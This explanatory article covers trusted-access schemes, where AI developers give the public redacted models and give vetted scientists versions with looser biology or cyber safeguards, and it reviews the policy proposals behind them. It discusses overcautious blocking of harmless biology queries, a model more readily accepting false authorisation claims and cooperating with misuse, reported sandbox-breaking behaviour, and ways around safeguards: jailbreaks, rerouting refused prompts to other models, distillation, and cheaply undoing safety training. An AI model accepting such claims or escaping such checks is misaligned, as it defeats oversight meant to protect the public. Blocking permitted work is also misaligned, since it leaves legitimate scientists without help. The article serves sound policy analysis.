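# Redacted public AI models and fuller versions for vetted scientists

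## Why give the public and vetted scientists different versions of an AI model?

Several companies that build large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now offer their strongest models in two versions. The public gets a redacted model, from which the developer withholds the most dangerous help with biology, chemistry or computer hacking. Scientists and security specialists who pass a check of their identity, institution, security and intended use get a fuller version, which answers more of the requests that the public one refuses. Developers call this a trusted-access program. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) all had one by 5 September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

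The public and vetted scientists get different versions because some knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To produce a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a common drug that lowers high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash.

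A language model usually receives only text, whereas a laboratory head who is asked about growing a virus knows who is asking. A vaccine developer and an attacker can type the same question, and either can say they work at a university. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

Computer security has the same difficulty. Defenders must find a program's flaws before they can repair them, and intruders look for the same flaws. A developer can sometimes allow part of this work and block the rest. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, since 1 September 2026 the company has let its public model find software vulnerabilities but not write exploits, the code that uses a vulnerability to break in. The division is imprecise, because the public model also refuses penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find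 its weak points, often at its owner's request.

Researchers and attackers are also not always different kinds of people. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which users had tried to use Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes one of them, a grant application for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. In another, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Work like the chikungunya project can lead to vaccines and treatments, and work like the bird flu project can help scientists recognise a natural strain that might start a pandemic. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted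 scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* refers to the blocked users simply as scientists. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and the techniques, so outsiders cannot judge whether it read these cases correctly.

How much this matters depends on how much a model adds to what a determined person could find anyway. Anthropic says that Fable 5, the public model it launched in June 2026, outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities that are not available anywhere else. This is the company's assessment of its own product, and the bird flu case does not test it, because Anthropic's safeguards kept the researcher on weaker models that the company estimated gave only limited help.

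The benefit to legitimate science has somewhat firmer support. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1, its version for vetted users, design proteins that bind to chosen targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Two outside organisations then tested the designs in the laboratory. Anthropic reported that nearly 50% of the designs worked across 12 targets, where 10–15% is typical. Someone who brings a molecular-design task to the public version gets a weaker model instead.

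A developer that offers only one version of a model has to leave some users without what they need. It can keep the model from nearly everyone, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It can also release the model with a broad block, as Anthropic did two months later with Fable 5, which blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic expected the safeguard to block many harmless requests, and accepted this because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Even after a large correction in August, the company said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A second version for vetted users can give those professionals the model without loosening the block for everyone else.

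### Two meanings of "redacted"

A developer can redact a model in two ways. One is to let the model learn hazardous material and then stop it from answering questions on the subject. The other, called data filtering, is to remove the material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Anthropic uses safeguards to block some uses of Fable, the public version, and gives vetted users looser safeguards in Mythos. The two versions therefore perform almost identically on most work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* (as of 17 November 2026). Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards are triggered. The gap is smaller than the standard error of 3.5 to 4.5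 points that the company gave for its September results on the same test.

OpenAI's description of its scheme for biologists also points to blocking. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers approved institutions "a less restricted version of our services", in which OpenAI's models may answer dual-use questions in more detail.

If a developer only blocks hazardous answers, the model still contains the hazardous knowledge, and anyone who finds a jailbreak (a way of phrasing or staging a request that gets past the safeguards) can reach it. So can a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned. A model trained on filtered data should contain much less of this knowledge, provided the filtering worked. But blocking makes tiered access much easier, because the developer can loosen the safeguards for a single approved account without changing the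 model. To serve vetted scientists, the developer of a filtered model would have to train a second model or train the first one further on the missing material.

### One virology request, two accounts

Suppose a virologist with an ordinary Claude account selects Fable in the autumn of 2026 and asks for help planning a weakened virus strain for a live vaccine. Before Fable answers, a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that flags material in restricted areas, checks the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page current in October 2026, the checks cover everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results and stored memory. A paper the virologist attached could trigger the block even if the question did not.

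Virology is on the list of restricted subjects, so the classifier will probably flag the request. Claude then falls back to Opus 5, a capable model with less biological ability, and runs the request again in the same conversation. The virologist sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus 5 until the user switches back, which may set off the classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation. Opus 5 has its own safeguards and may block the request too. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead of continuing with a weaker answer. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charged, as of September 2026, for biology requests that its classifiers stopped before any answer appeared.

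That help page covers Fable 5 and 5.1. For Fable 5.2, the public version in November 2026, blocked biology requests still went to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Now suppose the virologist's institution has gone through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, and the virologist sends the same request to Mythos 5.2. The underlying model is the one the public account had selected, but its biology safeguards are looser to suit professional research, so Mythos should answer the request itself instead of switching to Opus 5. Anthropic says that using Mythos models requires it, by default, to retain data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

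Versions for vetted scientists have looser safeguards, but they still have some. At the June launch The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a plan to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. By 1 September Anthropic was describing a narrower change, a version that has safeguards designed for professional research and development and keeps all other safeguards in place. OpenAI likewise says that its special-access models still block answers associated with weaponization.

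### From May 2025 to November 2026

The arrangement took about eighteen months to reach this form.

- May 2025: Anthropic activates AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that includes limits on certain hazardous requests, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) described the step that September; IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, gives the month.
- April 2026: Anthropic decides against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview and gives it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, as Anthropic set out in the model's system card, its published safety assessment.
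- 29 May 2026: OpenAI announces wider trusted access to its GPT-Rosalind model for vetted developers and US government partners, in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.
- June 2026: Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.
- Between June and September 2026: Anthropic withdraws Mythos 5, then restores it for a set of US organizations after the lifting of export controls.
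- 7 August 2026: Anthropic announces a narrower biology classifier for Fable 5.
- 1 September 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and says that the first life scientists have enrolled in its verification program.
- By 10 November 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and organizations can apply for the latter.
- Late 2026: the United Kingdom sets up an AI Biosecurity Lab, to which Google DeepMind plans to offer trusted access to Gemini models, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

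### What a tiered scheme has to get right

Any such scheme has to separate the versions, choose the users and watch the use.

A developer that offers two versions must decide which one should answer each of thousands of possible questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, has attempted this from outside the companies. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) describes its BioTIER benchmark, which consists of 542 prompts written by PhD-level experts. Some concern the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and SecureBio thinks developers should restrict these. Others are potentially risky but should be available to verified researchers. The rest are benign or close to the boundary, and everyone should get an answer to them. Under this scheme, a developer has to draw two lines, because even the fuller version needs a limit.

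Developers drawing these lines must choose between blocking some harmless requests and allowing some dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, but it has been reducing their number. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing, and biology blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, as Help Net Security reported from Anthropic's early tests. These figures don't measure how many dangerous requests got through. The evidence on that is the company's statement that the newer safeguards are as robust as the older ones. What a model blocks can also change after release. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, and in early November 2026 one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts jumped from about 37% to 57%.

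People can also get around a developer's restrictions by using other models. Business Standard reported that Anthropic traced the chikungunya request to an intermediary platform that sent prompts rejected by Claude to other companies' models with looser safeguards. Another method is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's answers and can then release it without adequate safeguards.

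Choosing the users is hard because an attacker may also be a qualified scientist. The chikungunya application described its researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. Anthropic also cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programs. A state program can employ people with doctorates, publications and a proper laboratory, so checking credentials alone would let in some of the most capable attackers. OpenAI says it also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and the intended use. But strict conditions also exclude honest scientists. OpenAI limits its program to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and on 1 September 2026 Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organizations.

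Monitoring matters more for the fuller version than for the public one because the fuller version blocks fewer requests. It also lets reviewers judge a user's requests together over time. The bird flu researcher worked with Claude for weeks, and a reviewer with the whole record could see where the work was heading, which no single question would show. Vetting should help too. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya request, the operator came back with new identities, which ought to be harder for a user whose access depends on a named institution.

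Some customers do not want an AI company to keep a record of their prompts. Anthropic plans to address this with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. Customers will store the data on cloud infrastructure they control, and automated monitoring will run there. Anthropic says customers will by default do any human review themselves, so the first people to review a suspicious exchange will usually work for the same organisation as the person who wrote the prompts.

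## Who has proposed tiered access, and what is the argument for it?

Policy researchers proposed tiered access several years before OpenAI and Anthropic built their programs for scientists. In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, introduced the term structured access. People debating AI at the time often treated release as a choice between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model private. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes structured access as an arrangement in which a developer keeps the model and lets people use it through an interface the developer controls. The developer can then enforce rules, monitor use and cut off anyone who breaks them.

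Structured access is a way for a developer to keep control of a model, but it does not settle who should get fuller access. Later proposals address this by sorting tools, training data, users' questions or whole AI systems into levels of risk.

### From structured access to Biosecurity Data Levels

*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), an early proposal, suggested that developers vet users before granting access to a model or its training data, much as banks run "know your customer" checks before opening an account.

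The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed differential access for computer security in its 2025 report *Asymmetry by Design*. Differential access aims to get AI hacking skills to defenders sooner and more fully than to attackers. The institute described three kinds of access, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous. A developer can promote access by making a low-risk capability widely available and helping defenders adopt it. It can manage access by giving the capability to users it has checked. Or it can deny access by default and make exceptions for a few defenders, so that they can prepare before attackers have something similar. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to partners doing defensive work resembles denial by default. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, recommends the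 same privilege for qualified people working on biological defence.

Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats. They interviewed developers and funders who had tried or considered restricting access, and then 15 other experts. The framework covers AI models that learn from biological data and predict or design things such as proteins. It sorts these tools into four risk levels, and the checks on a user depend on the tool's level and on what the user receives. Someone who downloads the whole model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, which isn't possible for someone who uses it through an API, a connection to a copy that the developer hosts.

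| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model of many protein or genome sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
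| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens' genomes, and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

A user might need only a working institutional email address and a plausible affiliation to count as identifiable and legitimate. To show a reason for access, the user might also present a government ID and publications. Checking the project can include reviewing grant papers and calling a colleague who knows the plans. If developers host a tool instead of releasing it, the vetting requirement drops by one step, which gives them a reason to host.

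*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes acting earlier, on the data used to train biological models. It would sort the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), based on what an AI model could learn from each kind.

| Level | What the data could teach an AI model | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
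| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Managed access, with logs and limits on download volume |
| BDL-2 | For virus families that could cause pandemics in animals: which hosts they infect, how they cross to humans, how they survive outside a host and how they escape detection | Accreditation of each user's identity |
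| BDL-3 | For virus families likely to infect humans: transmissibility, severity, escape from immunity and resistance to treatments or vaccines | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | For virus families likely to cause human pandemics: variants that spread better, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance, inside a secure environment with the strictest monitoring |

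The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated. Researchers would run their code inside the secure environments and take out only results that pass a check, as users of some health records already do. The rules would cover only newly created data, because nobody can take back what is already public.

Bloomfield and colleagues present the levels as hypotheses. They assume that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does before it can predict dangerous traits. Some models already predict how well a virus will replicate from genetic sequences alone, and if that approach works broadly, the levels will need revision. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This exemption helps once officials recognise an outbreak, but not in the weeks before, when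 a few laboratories may hold the only useful data. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic, examines this problem.

Axios reported in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers, who met for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, endorsed controls on data in general.

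Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose in *Know Your Scientist* that universities and other employers do much of the checking. Researchers would apply through their institution, which would confirm their identity and vouch for the project. The company hosting the tool would then look for results that do not fit the stated purpose. If a vaccine researcher's designs resembled influenza proteins, the company would review them and clear the researcher. It would question a user more closely if they had promised to study mitochondrial genomes and produced the same designs. An institution that kept vouching for the wrong people would lose access.

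### BioTIER sorts the questions

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark comes closest to the companies' current practice because it sorts questions that a user might ask a general language model, while the proposals for biological tools and data do not cover which questions a company's chatbot should answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) recommends a different rule for each of three classes of question.

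- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers a tiny fraction of biology, such as protocols for obtaining live high-risk pathogens and detailed guidance on getting past the screening of DNA orders. Developers should remove this material from training data, and their models should refuse it to everyone. The only exception is for researchers who test whether the removal worked.
- Biomedical DURC (149 prompts) takes its name from "dual-use research of concern". It includes detailed information on general methods of engineering viruses and measuring quantities of pathogens. The public should get a refusal, and verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work should get an answer.
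- Related Biology (144 prompts) includes ordinary biology and harmless questions about risky subjects. Models should answer these for anyone.

A separate label marks prompts about select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most closely. A developer could use it to open the Biomedical DURC class to a verified scientist while still blocking questions about those agents.

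For Catastrophe Avoidance, Marshall and colleagues want both data filtering and blocking. Filtering is less suitable for the dual-use class because verified scientists need a model trained on the material.

Funding may matter in judging these proposals. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, supported both BioTIER and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework, and several AI companies helped cover BioTIER's costs. Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the classification or the analysis.

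### MAIAM sorts whole AI systems

Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, published their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) in September 2026. They want regulators or national AI safety institutes to assign every AI system to one of three tiers. "AI for Learning" would be open to anyone, without identification, and include only systems of limited ability. "AI for Exploration" would serve research and development, with registration and monitoring that tighten as the systems become more capable. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" would be for vetted organisations, and Toh and Jain say developers should not publish the weights of systems in this tier.

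A regulator would rate each system on four scales: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure or misuse in its field (D), and a combined measure of usage and safety (S). Each rating points to a tier, and the system goes into the highest one:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

"Usage" here means the purpose the developer declares for the system, not what a user says when applying. A declared purpose can raise a system's tier but never lower it. A tutoring system for schools still goes into the top tier if tests show dangerous capabilities near the frontier. Demonstrated safety then determines how freely people can use the system within its tier. The evidence includes dangerous-capability tests, an incident record and a test of whether the safeguards survive deliberate retraining. A system without that evidence gets the narrowest access or moves up a tier until the developer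 supplies it.

Toh and Jain also express access as a number X between 0 (nobody) and 1 (anonymous download for all), with a ceiling:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The ceiling B cannot rise as capability, autonomy or consequences increase, and it cannot fall as demonstrated safety improves. The formula gives no values for B, so it fixes only the direction in which access should change. It also combines declared purpose and safety in the single variable S, although the two can have opposite effects on access. For example, a system for air-traffic control may have an excellent safety record, but its purpose places it in the most restricted tier.

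Taken literally, MAIAM is stricter than the companies' programs. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with some of its capabilities blocked. But MAIAM would reserve a system that capable for vetted organisations, unless a regulator counted the blocked version as a separate, less capable system.

### What has to be true for tiered access to work

These proposals would check people and give more to those who pass. The case for doing so needs three premises:

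- Most of the legitimate demand for restricted help comes from people whom a developer can identify.
- Vetting costs an attacker more than it costs a scientist.
- An attacker needs capability from the restricted model and cannot get it elsewhere.

Feldman and colleagues support the premise about identifiable users by noting that a protein design has little practical effect until someone makes and tests it, which usually requires an institution or a formal collaboration. They see little reason for people outside such institutions to use tools that could design a pandemic agent on their own.

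The premise fails if many legitimate users work outside recognised institutions. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried about new and poorly funded organisations, particularly in the Global South, which find it harder to prove that they are legitimate. The premise also fails if a developer blocks so much that ordinary users need the blocked answers. Feldman and colleagues distinguish specialised biological tools from popular language models, which large parts of the population use for good reasons, so their argument carries over to a chatbot only if the blocked area is narrow. Fable 5 did not meet that condition at launch, when it blocked almost all biology queries, including many that a student might ask. BioTIER comes closer, because Marshall and colleagues say that harmless questions about virology, biosafety and even bioweapons should be answered for everyone.

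Scientists already pass institutional checks for laboratory work and grants, so Feldman and colleagues expect vetting for model access to add little burden. An attacker would have to obtain or fake a position, invent a credible project and then use the model under a traceable name. But a state can set up a front institution, and a scientist with a real position can misuse the model. Marshall and colleagues add that users can share or forge credentials, and that identity is easier to verify than intent. Vetting may also burden honest scientists more than Feldman and colleagues expect. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the committees that control access to US genomic data can take months to answer.

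Feldman and colleagues accept that their scheme works best against people acting alone and cannot fully stop a well-resourced state. But they argue that banks have learned to detect owners who hide behind complicated company structures. They do not measure what vetting costs either side, so their confidence depends on the comparison with banking.

The premise about capability has the most evidence against it. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers on the 398 prompts that they want restricted. DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download, answered 379 of them. A person using the best combination of six models would have got answers to 388. An attacker whom Claude refuses can therefore usually get an answer from another model.

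Marshall and colleagues recorded whether a model gave the substance of what the prompt requested, but did not check whether the answer was accurate or useful in a laboratory. They also note that open models trail the strongest closed ones, and cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that put the gap at four months in May 2026. If that is right, withholding a new capability from the public may deny it to attackers for months rather than years. Those months still help defenders who get the capability first, so differential access depends less than a simple ban does on keeping the capability scarce permanently.

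It is also uncertain how much harm the answers enable. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory procedures with or without help from mid-2025 models. The help produced no statistically significant overall improvement, but there were signs of improvement on some steps, and so many participants in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If novices fail because they lack practical skill, withholding text from them prevents less harm than it seems to. The trial did not test experts or the stronger models of 2026, and Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 offers capabilities unavailable elsewhere concerns highly complex work.

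Skilled attackers have the most to gain from a capability that only the strongest models offer, but some of them work for states or hold real scientific posts, and vetting is least likely to stop those people. The case for tiers is therefore strongest when attackers are skilled enough to use expert help but unable to pass as members of a trusted institution. None of the proposals estimates how many such people there are.

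### One strict model for everyone

A developer could avoid vetting by offering one model that refuses dangerous requests from everybody. Compared with this policy, tiered access always adds some risk, because an attacker might pass the checks or steal a verified scientist's account, and an insider might abuse their access. The benefit to legitimate scientists has to justify that risk.

Strict models might also block fewer scientists by mistake if safeguards keep becoming more precise. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May and July 2026. Its refusal rate for restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answer rate for harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points.

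Proponents reply that even a perfect classifier is given only the question, not the identity of the person asking, so a single strict model has to refuse dual-use questions from scientists and attackers alike. The strictest models are also imperfect classifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted prompts, the highest share of any model in the study, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, the lowest share.

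Marshall and colleagues adopt the strict policy for the most dangerous material and want all leading developers to share it as a minimum. They argue that one company's refusals protect little if an attacker can get answers from a comparably capable model elsewhere. But a mistake in a shared standard could spread to every developer that adopts it. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in one of the restricted themes, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety reasons.

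### One open model for everyone

The opposite policy is to publish the weights and let everyone use the same model. Users can run the model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, audit it and avoid dependence on a few companies, and researchers can reproduce results. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act on them.

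Openness also suits the way universities reward scientists. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) points out that promotion committees took years to give credit for open software, and that most would not value a tool with managed access in the same way. Hosting such a tool also costs money for as long as people use it. Much of the newest work on biological models happens in academic laboratories, so voluntary proposals like Carter and Butchello's may have little effect there.

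Carter and Butchello reply that publishing a model does not necessarily make it accessible. Many scientists lack the computing power and technical skill to run one, so a hosted version can reach more people while the host watches for unusual use. Toh and Jain object to releasing weights because the developer can no longer monitor, update or withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it, and a user can cheaply remove its safeguards. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 open model, with less than $200 of computing. Regulators therefore learn little about the altered copies from a safety test of the original.

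Toh and Jain would keep weights open for less capable systems, where they think the benefits outweigh the harm an altered copy could do. They concede that some frontier weights will leak, and that developers in some countries will publish theirs regardless of what others decide. They claim only that restricting access makes the spread of the strongest models rarer and more expensive.

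## How does lifting safeguards for a vetted user work?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can use safety classifiers that are separate from the model and loosen them for a single account, which is called a classifier exemption. Refusal training changes the model itself, so the model declines certain requests no matter who sends them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, Mythos is Fable with a classifier exemption, and both have identical weights.

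Anthropic was granting exemptions before it used either name. In its 2025 report on the stricter protections introduced with Claude Opus 4, it said that it let some users access models whose output the classifiers did not restrict. It vetted those users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate and complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information.

### From written rules to a boundary

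Fable 5's biology classifier starts from what Anthropic calls a constitution, a written collection of rules about which content to allow and which to catch. In an invented example, a rule might allow a question about how the measles vaccine works but restrict a request to plan how to grow measles virus for a new vaccine.

Anthropic then builds training data from the constitution and trains the classifier on it. The classifier has to generalise from those examples to requests that nobody anticipated, so the constitution needs to describe harmless material in detail as well as dangerous material. A constitution that described only the dangers would do little to help the classifier judge a nursing student's question that mentions a toxin.

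A classifier typically scores each request, and the developer chooses the score above which the classifier blocks requests. Anthropic illustrates this choice with a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful content, with dual-use content just short of the harmful end. Anthropic sets the boundary for blocking on the benign side of dual-use content, so the classifier also blocks some requests that it considers very likely harmless. This safety margin allows for scoring errors, since a dangerous request in unusual wording may score lower than it should.

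A developer can reduce false positives by moving the boundary towards the harmful end, but then any dangerous requests with low scores also get through. It can also train a better classifier, which separates harmless from dangerous requests more accurately and so needs less margin. Anthropic says that its August 2026 update moved the boundary and that the classifier had become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones.

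The right margin also depends on how much damage the model could do. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable in that area. Its classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to fire than Opus 5's, a weaker model.

### Fable 5 from June to August 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with biology safeguards so broad that almost every biology question triggered them, including benign ones. The company reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists would have triggered them far more often than that, because the average includes users such as accountants, who might never have asked about biology.

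At launch, Anthropic sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. By August it was sending blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5, but Help Net Security reported that blocked cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8 in November. The fallback model largely determined how well Fable performed in a restricted field. Anthropic reported in June that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers didn't flag requests, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did.

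Fallback makes a wide margin easier to tolerate, because a student who sets off the classifier by accident will usually still get an answer. It causes more trouble in long tasks, where an interruption can affect everything that follows. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that write software, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Fable scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

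Anthropic had planned to make some of these switches without telling the user. Researchers objected, and the company agreed to show an alert, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly a principal scientist at Anthropic, complained that the safeguards would hamper people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. An attacker learns less about where the boundary lies from a silent switch, but an honest scientist wouldn't know that a weaker model had done the analysis, which is a serious fault in a research tool.

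Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the constitution to add detailed exceptions for benign uses, and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research content. The new classifier produced the 85% cut in biology fallbacks that Anthropic announced on 7 August. Users could now ask Fable to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* described the change as "a rewrite, not a removal" and mentioned users whose sessions had previously stopped mid-task.

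The 85% is a relative reduction. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to all biology fallbacks across its products, but in September it applied the figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If Fable 5 blocked, say, 95% of biology requests at launch, an 85% cut in all fallbacks would leave it blocking about one in seven.

Professional biologists gained little, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. When Anthropic offered laboratories a discounted plan that August, it said researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to its Opus-class models for now.

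Anthropic doesn't count most of those blocks as errors, because it defines a false positive as the classifier firing on content outside its scope, and dual-use research is inside the scope. A virologist planning a vaccine can have a harmless request blocked while the classifier is working as Anthropic trained it to. More retraining won't help that virologist unless Anthropic changes the rule for everyone or finds out who is asking.

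### The switch on the account

Vetting provides information that the classifier cannot get from the text. Once an organisation has passed, Anthropic applies different safeguards to its use of the model. Each exemption covers one field. The Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the biology safeguards and the Cyber Verification Program loosens those on hacking, so a vaccine laboratory does not also get help with writing exploits. Mythos keeps some biology safeguards, so the boundary for a vetted biologist would lie somewhere between dual-use research and clearly harmful content on Anthropic's scale.

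Vetting happens before the conversation begins, which matters because a user can try to persuade a model to help. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept unverifiable claims of authorisation and to cooperate with misuse. Someone who tells the model that they run a licensed laboratory may therefore get help they shouldn't. Typing the same claim into Fable does not change the safeguards on the account.

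Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a narrower product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether a customer has fixed them. Claude Enterprise customers can use Claude Security without joining the verification program for security work. Because the product limits what people can do with the model, Anthropic can give the model's abilities to customers it has not vetted for direct access.

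Because the exemption is a setting, a developer could make it narrower than a whole field. The developer could lift virology safeguards for one named project, exclude a list of pathogens from the exemption, or let the exemption lapse when a grant ends. BioTIER's label for select agents could supply the list of pathogens.

### A million biology requests

The effect of an exemption is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented, apart from the 85% cut, and they describe a million biology requests sent to a public model:

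- Attackers send 100 of them, disguised as professional research.
- Scientists send 40,000 dual-use requests. There are 2,000 scientists, and each sends 20.
- Everyone else sends 959,900 ordinary questions about health, schoolwork and the like.

Suppose the classifier catches 95% of dual-use requests, whether an attacker or a scientist sends them. At launch it blocks nearly all biology, including 95% of ordinary questions. A narrower classifier then cuts the share of ordinary questions blocked to 11%, which reduces total blocks by 85%. The developer then vets 1,600 of the 2,000 scientists and exempts them from the classifier, but five of the attackers' 100 requests come from accounts that also passed the vetting.

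| Sender | Requests | Blocked at launch | Blocked by the narrower classifier | Blocked after 1,600 scientists are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| Scientists | 40,000 | 38,000 | 38,000 | 7,600 |
| Everyone else | 959,900 | 911,905 | 105,589 | 105,589 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 143,684 | 113,279 |

The narrower classifier blocks over 800,000 fewer requests from the public, but the 2,000 scientists still have an average of 19 out of 20 requests blocked. The exemption lifts the blocks for 1,600 of those scientists and changes nothing for the other 400 or the public.

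Even the narrower classifier blocks about 1,500 harmless requests for every malicious one. Malicious requests are so rare that harmless ones make up most of almost any list of blocked requests, however good the classifier is. So a developer cannot treat a block as evidence that the sender meant harm, and needs evidence such as a pattern over many requests before it closes an account.

The exemption raises the number of malicious requests that get through from five to about ten out of 100, because nothing stops the five sent from vetted accounts. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on the alternative. Without vetting, the developer could give scientists the same relief only by loosening the classifier for everyone, until it caught 19% of dual-use requests instead of 95%. Scientists would still lose 7,600 requests, as they do with the exemption, but 81 of the attackers' 100 requests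 would get through.

The comparison holds for other numbers too. Let *h* be the hit rate, *e* the share of scientists' requests that the developer exempts, and *v* the share of malicious requests that come from vetted accounts. The fraction of malicious requests that get through is then:

- with exemptions for vetted users: 1 − *h*(1 − *v*)
- with a looser classifier for everyone that gives scientists the same relief: 1 − *h*(1 − *e*)

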